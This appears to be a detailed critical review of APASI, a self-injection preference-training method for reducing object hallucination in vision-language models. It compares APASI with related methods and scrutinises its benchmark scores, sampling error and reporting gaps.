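| APASI-Base | SI-23k | 1 | 0.2 |
| APASI-IACL | SI-23k | 3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| APASI-Scaled | SI-130k | 1 | 0.2 |

No version combines the larger dataset with the curriculum. A round on SI-23k takes almost nine hours on eight V100 processors. Describing the photographs and injecting the errors take 80 minutes each, the graph takes three minutes, and training takes six hours. The image encoder stays fixed throughout, so the training can change how the model uses visual features but not the features themselves.

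### Other ways of inserting errors

Several earlier methods also insert errors on purpose, but most start from a reference answer instead of the model's own description. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which takes 17,000 questions and answers from LLaVA's instruction data and treats the answers as the better responses. GPT-4V receives the image and the answer and writes a "highly confusing" version of each answer with the same general meaning. The prompt suggests adding objects that often occur in such scenes, changing numbers or relations, and altering attributes such as colour.

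In one example, the original answer describes two men in a small boat with a television on board. GPT-4V added fishing poles and changed the description so that both men were watching the television. Because GPT-4V receives the photograph, it can avoid adding something that is really there, which APASI's program cannot do. But the method depends on a stronger commercial model, and the errors reflect what GPT-4V treats as a plausible mistake.

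POVID then adds a second kind of error during training. A program adds noise to the image, and at each position the model picks the most probable next token, given the noisy image and the preceding words of the correct answer. After "knife and", for example, a moderately noisy image makes "fork" more probable than "plate", although the photograph shows a plate. With too much noise, the model starts to write about pixels. Because each choice follows the correct words, one error does not lead to the next, and the resulting text is not necessarily one the model would write on its own.

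HALVA (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) also starts from correct answers, but it alters individual phrases and aligns the model at the phrase level. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) groups HALVA with POVID and lists 21,500 training examples for it.

BPO is closer to APASI because its errors come from the model itself. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) drew about 168,000 reference answers from three datasets: detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, questions about text-heavy images, and LLaVA's instruction data. They made the worse responses in two ways.

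One way is to add noise to the image features before the model answers. For a photograph of a bear, adding more noise made "bear" less probable and the common words "person", "man" and "woman" more probable, until they were more probable than "bear". The other way is to give the correct answer to Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, and tell it to pretend it can see the image and to change some details of the answer in ways that would "still be common in reality". The prompt includes examples, such as replacing a dog beside a boy with a cat.

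Like APASI, the Vicuna step uses the model's own language habits without the image. But Vicuna can rewrite the whole answer and change attributes and numbers as well as objects. APASI controls the error more tightly, since a program chooses the object and its place in the text. But it covers fewer kinds of mistakes, because its injected sentences always say that an object is present.

*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents STIC, a method that needs no reference answers. The model describes 6,000 unlabelled COCO photographs in response to a long prompt that covers the main subjects, setting, mood and colours. These descriptions become the better responses. For about half of the worse responses, the model is given one of eight misleading prompts, such as "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may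 exist in the scene." For the others, it is given an ordinary prompt and a copy of the image with changed colours or lower resolution. During training, both responses appear with a neutral prompt.

Deng and colleagues assume that such prompts produce a worse response with high probability, but some of their examples are poor imitations of hallucination. For a photograph of wine glasses on a table, the misled model described a waiter and other things "just out of frame" but openly presented them as imaginary. For a blurred picture of a child with a birthday cake, the worse response was less detailed than the better one but not obviously wrong. A model could learn to tell the responses in these pairs apart by style or detail. Lu and colleagues similarly criticize STIC and POVID, arguing that misleading prompts and damaged images don't accurately reproduce real hallucination patterns.

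STIC addresses the problem in outcome B of the earlier DPO example, where both responses become less likely. Deng and colleagues add a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the better response, but its weight is only 1/1,024.

### The case for using natural errors

Yang, Luo and colleagues object to injected errors in general. DPO lowers the probability of the worse response in each pair, so if the model doesn't tend to make the error in that response, training suppresses a sentence the model would rarely have written. The model's real errors never appear in the pairs and may not become much less likely.

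The OPA-DPO method starts with 4,800 images and prompts. The model answers each prompt, then GPT-4V receives the image, the model's answer and a reference answer, marks how serious the errors in each sentence are, and corrects them with as few changes as possible. The model's original text, with its natural errors, serves as the worse response, and the corrected text and the reference answer both serve as better responses.

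Another problem with correction is that the model may be very unlikely to write the corrected text. If training raises the probability of a correction from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ and leaves the probability of the worse response unchanged, the loss at β = 0.1 drops from 0.693 to 0.095. Little loss then remains to reduce, yet the model will still almost never produce the corrected text.

Yang, Luo and colleagues call a response "on-policy" if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold. Taken literally, this definition would exclude almost any long description, because even a typical one's total probability is tiny. In their experiments, they instead use the average log-probability per token, which is more meaningful. For 200 heavily corrected responses, this average barely changed after ordinary DPO.

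They first fine-tune the model on the corrected and reference answers, so that it becomes more likely to write such text, and then apply DPO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this extra step reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object from 22.6% to 11.6%. But the experiment changes how likely the model is to write the better responses, so it doesn't test whether natural errors work better than injected ones in the worse responses. It is also weak evidence against APASI, whose better responses are the model's own descriptions and therefore already on-policy.

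Yang, Luo and colleagues base their claim about injected errors on comparisons between whole methods, and the results for POVID are inconsistent. When they retested the published POVID model on Object HalBench, they found false objects in 50.7% of responses, compared with 55.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a false object was almost the same for both models, at 34.3% for POVID and 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

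In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report much larger improvements for POVID on the same two benchmarks, from 52.7% to 33.4% and from 35.5% to 28.7%. They reproduced earlier methods using either published models or training pairs, which may explain part of the difference. Because the reported benefit ranges from almost none to clear, we can't tell from POVID's scores whether training on injected errors works.

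### Provoking natural errors

HII-DPO, a method by Yang, Guo and colleagues, tries to collect natural errors more efficiently by using images that provoke them. The object detector GroundingDINO searches photographs for the 80 COCO classes. A program covers up one kind of object, such as the sink in a kitchen, and repeats the process until the detector no longer finds it. The model then describes the altered image ten times, and the program keeps the image if at least five descriptions still mention the missing object.

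The program builds the training pairs from these images one sentence at a time. It pairs two of the model's possible next sentences after the same opening text, one that names only objects the detector can find and one that names at least one object the detector cannot find. As in APASI, the responses share their beginning, so the training concentrates on a single sentence. But here the model wrote the false sentence with access to the image, and the program also checked the better sentence.

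This avoids several of APASI's weaknesses. An invented table is less likely to end up in the better response, and both sentences describe objects, so the model is less likely to learn a general preference for vague statements. But the method depends on an outside detector. If GroundingDINO misses a real object, the program labels a true sentence as false. The altered images are also unusual, and a model could learn to be cautious about covered areas in particular.

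Yang, Guo and colleagues report false objects in 4.0% of responses on Object HalBench after this training, far fewer than with POVID. The two methods differ in many other ways, including the images, the detector checks and the sentence-level pairs. SENTINEL, an earlier method that also compares single sentences that follow the same text, reached 5.5% on the same test without the altered images. Much of the advantage over POVID may therefore come from cleaner and more focused pairs.

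### The case for injecting errors

Injection is attractive mainly because nobody has to find the errors. Methods based on natural errors need a person, a stronger model or a detector to decide which response is worse. Lu and colleagues argue that this limits progress, because a fixed judge will start to miss subtle errors once the model in training becomes about as capable as the judge. With injection, the inserted sentence is already known, although in APASI it isn't guaranteed to be false.

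Zhou, Cui and colleagues also argue that when a model writes both responses, both may be wrong, and comparing them then gives poor guidance about the image. Yang, Luo and colleagues concede that this applies to RLAIF-V, in which the model writes both responses and a stronger model chooses the better one, and they consider it a reason why RLAIF-V needs so much data. POVID avoids the problem only if its reference answers are correct, which is doubtful because GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images. APASI leaves this problem in place and relies on the added error to make one response worse than the other.

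Using another model to correct responses or insert errors has a further drawback, since the correct and hallucinated responses may then differ in style as well as accuracy. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2023), which introduced the method HA-DPO, already tried to prevent this by training on pairs written in a consistent style. APASI comes close to a consistent style because one model writes everything except the openings that the templates supply.

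Two experiments changed the source of the errors but kept the rest of the method similar. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025), a paper on video descriptions, replaced a model's own false descriptions with false descriptions written by GPT-4o. The model's own descriptions reduced both object and action hallucinations more. This supports APASI's choice to have the model write its own errors, as well as Yang, Luo and colleagues' view that errors should resemble the model's own.

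Pi and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of better and worse responses, taking the worse ones either from the model's ordinary responses or from those it gave when noise had weakened the image. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual abilities, the model scored 31.7 before training, 32.4 after training with its ordinary responses and 34.3 after training with those provoked by noise. Nobody had checked whether the ordinary responses contained errors, so many of those pairs may have contrasted two acceptable answers. The result favours provoked errors over unfiltered responses, but it does not show how provoked errors compare with natural errors that someone has identified, as in OPA-DPO and HII-DPO.

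## How did self-injected training score on the benchmarks?

All three versions of APASI reduced the share of false objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions. Lu and colleagues report these results, where lower is better for CHAIR and higher is better for F1 (all values are percentages):

| Model | CHAIR-s, COCO | CHAIR-i, COCO | CHAIR, AMBER | F1, AMBER questions | F1, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
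| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.9 |
| APASI-Base (23,000 pairs) | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| APASI-IACL (three rounds) | 31.7 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| APASI-Scaled (130,000 pairs) | 23.2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 86.7 | 85.0 |

Training on the larger dataset reduced the share of COCO descriptions containing a false object from about half to less than a quarter. Three rounds of training on the smaller dataset helped less, and the AMBER score was only 0.3 points better than after a single round.

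For AMBER's descriptions, Lu and colleagues report only CHAIR, the average share of false objects. They omit Hal, the share of descriptions with any false object, and Cover, the share of real objects mentioned. The omission matters because a model can improve on CHAIR without improving much on Hal. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after ordinary DPO on the pairs from BPO, which also contain deliberately provoked errors. CHAIR on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, but Hal fell only from 36.4% to 35.7%, because the descriptions had become fuller and Cover had risen from 51.0% to 58.4%.

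Lu and colleagues also applied the base version to two newer models, each of which made its own training pairs:

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 38.1 | 8.8 | 42.5 | 75.6 |
| with APASI-Base | 28.8 | 7.2 | 44.2 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.4 | 9.5 | 62.0 | 92.3 |
| with APASI-Base | 23.8 | 6.2 | 63.7 | 93.5 |

Qwen2-VL has a different design from the LLaVA models, so its large improvement is the best evidence that the method isn't specific to LLaVA. But Lu and colleagues don't report AMBER or POPE scores for either model, and they trained no model larger than 7 billion parameters. They did test the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 without APASI training. Its CHAIR-s was 49.2%, so nearly doubling the model's size helped much less than APASI did.

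MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench are tests of general ability, as is MMBench, which covers perception and reasoning. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on all three:

| Model | MMBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.3 | 30.5 | 63.4 |
| APASI-Base | 66.7 | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| APASI-IACL | 65.6 | 34.4 | 71.2 |
| APASI-Scaled | 67.2 | 32.2 | 70.1 |

The gain on LLaVA-Bench is uncertain. A more detailed table in the same paper lists the untrained model's score as 65.5 instead of 63.4, which would cut APASI-Base's improvement from 3.9 points to 1.8. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 tasks, and GPT-4 grades the answers, so scores could easily differ by two points between runs.

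### How much could be chance?

CHAIR-s is a percentage of descriptions, so its sampling error is easy to estimate. If a share *p* of *n* descriptions contain a false object, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a score near 50% on 500 descriptions is about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.1 points, or somewhat less when both models describe the same photographs, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The 12.9-point fall from the untrained model to APASI-Base is about four standard errors, and the 27.8-point fall to APASI-Scaled is more than nine.

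However, some of the published scores cannot come from 500 descriptions. With 500, every score would be a multiple of 0.2, because each description counts for a fifth of a percentage point. The untrained model's 51.0% and APASI-Scaled's 23.2% fit, but APASI-Base's 38.1% and APASI-IACL's 31.7% do not. Across the paper's tables, six different CHAIR-s values fail this check, and all six are what 63 descriptions would give:

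| Published CHAIR-s | Matching fraction | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7% | 20/63 | APASI-IACL, and APASI-Base with a different list of synonyms |
| 34.9% | 22/63 | APASI pairs combined with POVID's |
| 38.1% | 24/63 | APASI-Base and three other results |
| 39.7% | 25/63 | APASI-Base without weighting towards later sentences |
| 41.3% | 26/63 | injection rate of 0.5 |
| 66.7% | 42/63 | no guiding object |

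Only about one in sixteen possible scores matches a fraction of 63, so six matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Lu and colleagues used eight processors, and 500 photographs split eight ways come to 62 or 63 each. Some scores therefore probably cover only one processor's share of the photographs, which would also explain why 38.1% appears four times, including for the untrained LLaVA-1.6. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Lu and colleagues don't mention it.

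If it is right, APASI-Base's score has a standard error of about 6 points, and its improvement over the untrained model is only about twice the standard error of the difference. APASI-Scaled's result would be unaffected, since its score of 23.2% can come from 500 descriptions but not from 63. AMBER's 1,004 images provide separate evidence of an improvement. Judging by the share of descriptions with errors, a CHAIR score near 7.8% on AMBER has a standard error of at least 0.3 points. The fall to 6.0% is therefore probably real, and the fall to 3.5% almost certainly is.

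These estimates cover only the choice of photographs. APASI also picks sentences and templates at random, and a second training run might give a somewhat different model. Lu and colleagues report one score per version, without a range. A later paper, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), reports the mean and standard deviation of five test runs for its method, ViPSy, but these do not cover differences between training runs either.

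### Which parts of the method matter?

Lu and colleagues changed one part of APASI-Base at a time and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B again:

| Training | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | CHAIR, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| APASI-Base | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| None | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| Random absent objects instead of ones that often occur together | 44.4 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| No guiding object or template | 66.7 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
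| Only object words swapped | 49.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Later sentences not favoured | 39.7 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Reference descriptions as the better responses | 38.1 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

The random-object version tests whether the false objects need to be plausible. All three measures were worse with random objects, which suggests that plausibility helps. But random objects still produced about half of the improvement in CHAIR-s and a third of that in CHAIR-i. A model can evidently learn something useful, such as a general tendency to mention fewer objects, from pairs that don't resemble its usual mistakes.

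Training without a guiding object made the model worse than no training, raising CHAIR-i by half. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that an unguided sentence may be true, as in the kite example. This explains why such training wouldn't help, but not why the model got so much worse, since training on pairs of equally good responses should do little harm.

Another possible reason is that an unguided continuation often mentions few objects. DPO would then favour the original sentences partly because they name more objects, and the model would learn to name more, including ones that aren't in the image. In ordinary APASI, the inserted sentence always names an object, so the same mechanism would teach the model to name fewer. Counting the objects in each model's descriptions would test this, but Lu and colleagues don't report those counts.

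Swapping single words had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues attribute this to absurd errors, such as a man holding a car. But word swapping differs from APASI in more than the plausibility of its errors. In their example, the program swapped words in two sentences, including the first, which APASI never changes.

The evidence for favouring later sentences is weak. Lu and colleagues describe it as necessary, but removing it raised CHAIR-s by only 1.6 points, well within the sampling error, and left the AMBER score unchanged.

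The injection rate also affected the scores:

| Injection rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-s | 49.2 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| CHAIR-i | 15.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| CHAIR, AMBER | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

The COCO scores tend to get worse as the sentence replacement rate rises above 0.2. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model learns less from pairs whose two responses differ too obviously. The AMBER scores span only 0.4 points, so they barely support this conclusion.

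Qiu and colleagues offer some independent support. They divided BPO's training pairs into four groups according to how differently CLIP scored the two responses, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each group separately. False objects appeared in 41.3% and 43.0% of Object HalBench responses from the models trained on the two groups with the smallest differences, and in 51.0% and 52.7% of responses from the other two models. The results showed no clear trend when they measured the differences with a vision-language model's probabilities instead of CLIP.

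Losing training pairs does not explain the result at 0.1, although Lu and colleagues blame it. At this rate, the number of sentences to replace rounds to zero for about half of the descriptions, so those pairs are lost. When Lu and colleagues trained on a random 6,000 of the 23,000 pairs at the usual rate of 0.2, CHAIR-s was 46.0% and CHAIR-i was 12.9%. Training on half of the pairs should have worked at least as well as training on a quarter, but at 0.1 CHAIR-i and the AMBER score were both worse than before any training. The remaining pairs come only from longer descriptions, which may have affected the result, or the training run may have gone badly.

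More data clearly helped across training sets of 6,000, 23,000 and 130,000 pairs. Adding POVID's 17,000 pairs, which rely on GPT-4V, to the 23,000-pair set lowered CHAIR-s from 38.1% to 34.9%, but chance could explain that difference. Replacing the synonym list with a larger one lowered CHAIR-s to 31.7%, but CHAIR-i fell by only half a point.

Lu and colleagues compared falling, rising and constant injection rates for the three-round version, but only on MM-Vet. The falling rate gave the smoothest improvement and the best final score. It is unknown whether a falling rate also reduces hallucination more than a constant one, because APASI-IACL differs from APASI-Base in both the number of rounds and the injection rates.

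### Why did POPE not improve?

After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B was no better at POPE's yes-or-no questions, and two versions lost almost a point. Lu and colleagues then changed the prompt to "Describe the image and answer the question." The F1 scores rose for every model:

| Model | Ordinary POPE | With a description first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9 | 86.9 | 1.0 |
| APASI-Base | 85.6 | 87.0 | 1.4 |
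| APASI-IACL | 85.0 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| APASI-Scaled | 85.0 | 87.4 | 2.4 |

They say this is because APASI trains a model to describe images and does not directly improve its answers to questions. When the model describes the image first, it can base its answer on a description with fewer false objects. They point out that the models with better descriptions gained more from the new prompt.

The larger gains mostly reflect lower starting points. APASI-IACL gained one point more than the untrained model, but it started 0.9 points behind and ended 0.1 points ahead. APASI-Scaled ended half a point ahead. Treating POPE's questions as independent gives a single F1 score a standard error of about half a point, so the final scores are too close to show that the trained models answer better. The falls in the ordinary scores are also small, and LLaVA-1.5's descriptions helped its answers even before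 training, when about half of its detailed descriptions contained a false object.

The proposed mechanism is still plausible. In a pilot study for DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues put misleading statements before POPE questions and found that LLaVA-1.5-7B often abandoned a correct "no". A false object in the model's own description could mislead it in the same way. A direct test would have the trained and untrained models answer using each other's descriptions. If description quality is what matters, both models should answer better with the better descriptions.

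A shift towards answering "no" could also explain the ordinary POPE scores, since it can raise F1 on AMBER's questions while slightly lowering it on POPE. APASI shows this pattern. Qiu and colleagues also found it after ordinary DPO on BPO's pairs, with F1 rising from 74.7% to 83.9% on AMBER and falling from 85.8% to 84.3% on POPE.

*CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme example, LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with HA-DPO, an earlier method in which GPT-4 corrects the model's descriptions. After training, F1 on AMBER's questions rose from 74.7% to 80.5%, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.3%. The precision and recall in the paper's table imply that the model answered "no" to about 95% of the questions.

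APASI's AMBER F1 of about 86% is well above the 80% that a model would get by always saying "no", so it must still distinguish present from absent objects. Lu and colleagues don't publish accuracy, precision, recall or the yes-ratio, so we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from better discrimination, or whether POPE's faulty labels matter here. Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels favour models that say yes less often, so a small loss on POPE might disappear on RePOPE.

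A model can answer yes less often on POPE without losing F1. In HA-DPO's original paper, *Beyond Hallucinations*, training lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-ratio on all three splits and raised its F1 on each by about half a point to one point. Before training, the model had answered yes too often, particularly on the adversarial split, where its yes-ratio fell from 60.9% to 56.2%.

### Comparing APASI with other methods

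Lu and colleagues also compare APASI with ten earlier methods. Among those with complete hallucination scores, RLAIF-V, which uses a stronger open model to judge responses, comes closest to APASI-Scaled. RLAIF-V has a lower CHAIR-s (20.8% against 23.2%) and AMBER CHAIR (2.8% against 3.5%), but APASI-Scaled has a lower CHAIR-i on COCO (5.1% against 6.0%) and a much higher POPE F1 than RLAIF-V's 78.9%.

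On the ordinary scores, APASI beats all methods without external help on three of five hallucination measures. The paper claims four, but the fourth win depends on comparing APASI's POPE score after a description with the other methods' ordinary scores. SIMA, in which a model ranks its own responses, has a slightly higher F1 on AMBER (86.9% against 86.7%), and *Less is more*, a method that changes when the model stops writing, has a higher F1 on POPE (86.0% against 85.6% for the best version of APASI).

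Two entries in the comparison also appear to be in the wrong rows. Lu and colleagues give HA-DPO an AMBER CHAIR of 3.7% and CLIP-DPO 7.2%. Ouali and colleagues, who introduced CLIP-DPO, report the reverse and describe CLIP-DPO as much better than HA-DPO. Qiu and colleagues list the two in the same order as Ouali and colleagues. The F1 scores for AMBER's questions, 82.9% and 80.5%, are also swapped, but the POPE scores are in the correct rows.

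The mistake affects how APASI compares with these methods. With the entries corrected, all three versions of APASI have a lower AMBER CHAIR than HA-DPO, which depends on GPT-4. But CLIP-DPO, which uses CLIP to rank candidate descriptions and trains on 750,000 pairs, does better than APASI-Base and APASI-IACL and about as well as APASI-Scaled.

Even the corrected figure for HA-DPO isn't settled. *Beyond Hallucinations* contains no AMBER results, so later researchers had to test the method themselves or copy a score from someone who had. *PEA-DPO* (2026) and *P²-DPO* (2026), two later methods of preference training, both give 6.7%:

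| Where HA-DPO's scores appear | CHAIR, AMBER | Cover | Hal | Mean F1, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Hallucinations* | not tested | not tested | not tested | 86.9 |
| Ouali and colleagues | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | 84.3 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | not given |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | 6.7 | 49.8 | 30.9 | not given |
| *PEA-DPO* | 6.7 | 49.8 | 30.9 | not given |
| *P²-DPO* | 6.7 | not given | 30.9 | 86.9 |
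| Lu and colleagues | 3.7 | not given | not given | 84.3 |

The descriptions behind HA-DPO's 6.7% and 7.2% must have been very different, even though the figures are close, because one set covered half of the objects in the images and the other only a third. The model may have written less in one test because of a different length limit or prompt, or the researchers may have used different trained copies of HA-DPO. Identical values in several rows probably mean that one paper copied them from another, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

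The yes-or-no results also differ between papers. According to *Beyond Hallucinations*, HA-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's mean F1 on POPE from 86.1% to 86.9%, but in Ouali and colleagues' table it lowered the score from 85.9% to 84.3%. On AMBER's questions, *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) reports an F1 of 79.9% for HA-DPO, close to Ouali and colleagues' 80.5%. But it reports an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with their 68.3%, so the model answered very differently in the two evaluations.

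Whether POVID scores better than APASI-Base also depends on which paper's figure for POVID is used. Lu and colleagues report an AMBER CHAIR of 5.2% for POVID, below APASI-Base's 6.0%, while Compagnoni and colleagues report 7.4%.

The untrained model's scores vary less between tests on AMBER. Its CHAIR score is 7.6% in Compagnoni and colleagues' table, 7.7% in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), 7.8% in Lu and colleagues' table and 8.3% in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026). Scores vary more on Object HalBench, where the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a false object is 47.4% in Compagnoni and colleagues' table, 54.7% in Qiu and colleagues' table and 55.0% in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data*. With 300 photographs, each of these scores has a standard error of almost 3 points,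 so sampling could account for much of the range.

HA-DPO's Object HalBench score also varies, from 37.0% in Ko and colleagues' table to 39.9% in *PEA-DPO* and in Compagnoni and colleagues' table. A trained model's score is easier to interpret next to the untrained model's score from the same test. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), for instance, ordinary DPO reduced the share of responses with a false object from 53.0% to 37.7%. This 15.3-point drop is similar to APASI-Base's on COCO, but ranking the two methods would require running them on the same test.

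*PEA-DPO* calls direct comparison between methods "non-trivial" because they differ in their base models, data and training. Qiu and colleagues label results from other methods as not directly comparable, and *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) marks the scores it copied from other papers. Lu and colleagues' comparison has no such marks, so a reader can't tell which scores they measured and which they copied.

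### Has anyone repeated the results?

No independent team appears to have published a replication of APASI, and later papers have tended to leave it out of their comparisons. *PEA-DPO*, from August 2026, lists ten earlier methods that train on human or AI feedback, including POVID, HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, but not APASI. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* has the model correct its own responses to make training pairs, so APASI is an obvious comparison, but it isn't among the five methods chosen for that paper either.

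Another team could check whether the 38.1% holds for the full set without training a new model. The project's code page, *APASI* by davidluciolu, links to a trained model and to the self-injected data. The team could have the untrained and trained models describe the same 500 photographs, score the descriptions with the same program, and publish the number of descriptions behind each percentage. Repeating the training with several random seeds would take more computing, but many university groups could manage it, since each run takes about six hours on eight older processors.

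## Does a lower hallucination score mean that the model sees better?

Because APASI leaves the image encoder unchanged, training cannot improve the visual features the model receives, but it may improve how the model uses them. Scores could also improve without better use of the image if the model names fewer objects, answers "no" more often, or avoids phrases that distinguished the false sentences in training.

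### Naming fewer objects

CHAIR-s can fall without the model getting better at recognising anything. In the deletion test by Lu and colleagues, removing the fifth sentence from each of the untrained model's descriptions lowered CHAIR-s from 51.0% to 37.0%, slightly below the 38.1% that APASI-Base reached through training.

Whether APASI works partly in the same way depends on how much the trained model writes. Lu and colleagues report neither the length nor the coverage of its descriptions, but they print some examples in which both models describe the same photograph. Five of these pairs give the following totals, with each COCO class counted once per description:

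| | Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B | After APASI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 30 | 27 |
| Words | 533 | 438 |
| COCO classes named | 23 | 11 |

The trained model wrote 18% fewer words, roughly the effect of removing one sentence in every five or six, but the number of COCO classes it named fell by more than half. For a bedroom with bunk beds, the untrained model named beds, chairs and a potted plant, while the trained model named beds, comforters and pillows. CHAIR doesn't count comforters or pillows. Lu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method's success, so the averages over a full test could differ.

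Naming fewer objects lowers CHAIR-s even if the model is no more accurate. Suppose a share *H* of descriptions contain a false object, errors occur independently, and the model keeps only a fraction *k* of its mentions, chosen at random. The new share is then:

$$H' = 1-(1-H)^k$$

With *H* = 0.51, a model that randomly left out a third of the objects it would have named (*k* = 0.67) would score 38%, the same as APASI-Base. But random omissions would leave its CHAIR-i unchanged on average, whereas APASI-Base's fell from 13.7% to 9.2%. APASI-Base must therefore have dropped false objects more often than true ones. A model can do that without seeing the image any better, by leaving out the kind of detail that usually comes at the end of a description. Jo and colleagues lowered both CHAIR scores in this way by shortening the length limit.

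### Methods that report coverage

AMBER's Cover score makes it possible to check other methods for this effect. If a model's CHAIR score is 7.6%, about 7.6 false objects accompany every 92.4 correct ones. Multiplying by Cover then gives a rough number of false objects for every 100 that the annotators listed. The estimate is rough because AMBER averages both scores over images. The figures below come from Compagnoni and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues and *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, whose self-correction method is called AVES-DPO:

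| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Correct objects per 100 listed | False objects per 100 listed (estimate) | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (Compagnoni and colleagues) | 51.7 | 4.3 | 35.0% |
| REVERSE | 26.9 | 1.1 | 10.2% |
| *Less is more* | 49.1 | 2.6 | 22.7% |
| MFPO | 55.7 | 2.4 | 22.5% |
| AVES-DPO | 40.8 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Untrained (Qiu and colleagues) | 51.0 | 4.3 | 36.4% |
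| DPO on BPO's pairs | 58.4 | 3.4 | 35.7% |

REVERSE, a fine-tuning method that relies on GPT-4, has the lowest hallucination rate in the table. But its descriptions leave out about 25 correct objects to avoid three false ones. By the formula above, naming about half as many objects would alone have lowered the share of descriptions with an error from 35% to about 20%. So about 15 points of REVERSE's 25-point improvement could come from naming fewer objects. Some visually impaired users may still prefer descriptions that name fewer objects but contain fewer errors.

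AVES-DPO also reduced coverage, but by much less. Losing a fifth of the mentions at random would have left about 30% of descriptions with an error, but only 12.6% had one. *Less is more*, which changes when the model stops writing, removed over a third of the false objects but only about one in twenty of the correct ones. This suggests that many of LLaVA-1.5's last sentences add little except errors.

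After DPO on BPO's pairs, the model's CHAIR score fell and its coverage rose, so the lower score can't be explained by the model mentioning less. The preferred responses in BPO's pairs include detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, which may have taught the model to mention more. APASI's preferred responses are the model's own descriptions, so training on them doesn't push the model towards more complete descriptions in the same way.

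The same pairs can also raise coverage in one model and lower it in another. Qiu and colleagues trained two other models on BPO's pairs. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, coverage rose from 52.4% to 61.9%, and the share of descriptions with a false object rose from 33.9% to 45.7%. For the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which already covered 74.8% of objects, coverage fell to 66.5% and the share with a false object fell from 70.4% to 59.0%. Without the coverage figures, the LLaVA-OneVision-7B result would look like an improvement in hallucination.

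Newer models describe far more of each image, which makes this problem worse. *SAVAA* (2026), a paper on a method that strengthens a model's attention to the image, lists these scores for models before any treatment:

| Model | CHAIR, AMBER | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.8% | 63.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.7% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 7.5% | 74.2% | 62.2% |

Their CHAIR scores are almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B's 7.8%, but many more of their descriptions contain a false object. Ranking by Hal alone would therefore put Qwen3-VL-8B well behind that 2023 model. The attention method lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's Hal score to 51.3% while coverage fell only to 72.1%, so very little of the improvement came from saying less.

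Wang and colleagues cut descriptions off at different lengths and found that Cover and Hal generally rise together as the text gets longer. A fair test of APASI might therefore be to shorten the untrained model's descriptions by different amounts and plot Hal against Cover for each length. If the trained model's point falls on the same curve, shortening explains the gain. If the point lies below the curve, the trained model makes fewer errors at the same coverage.

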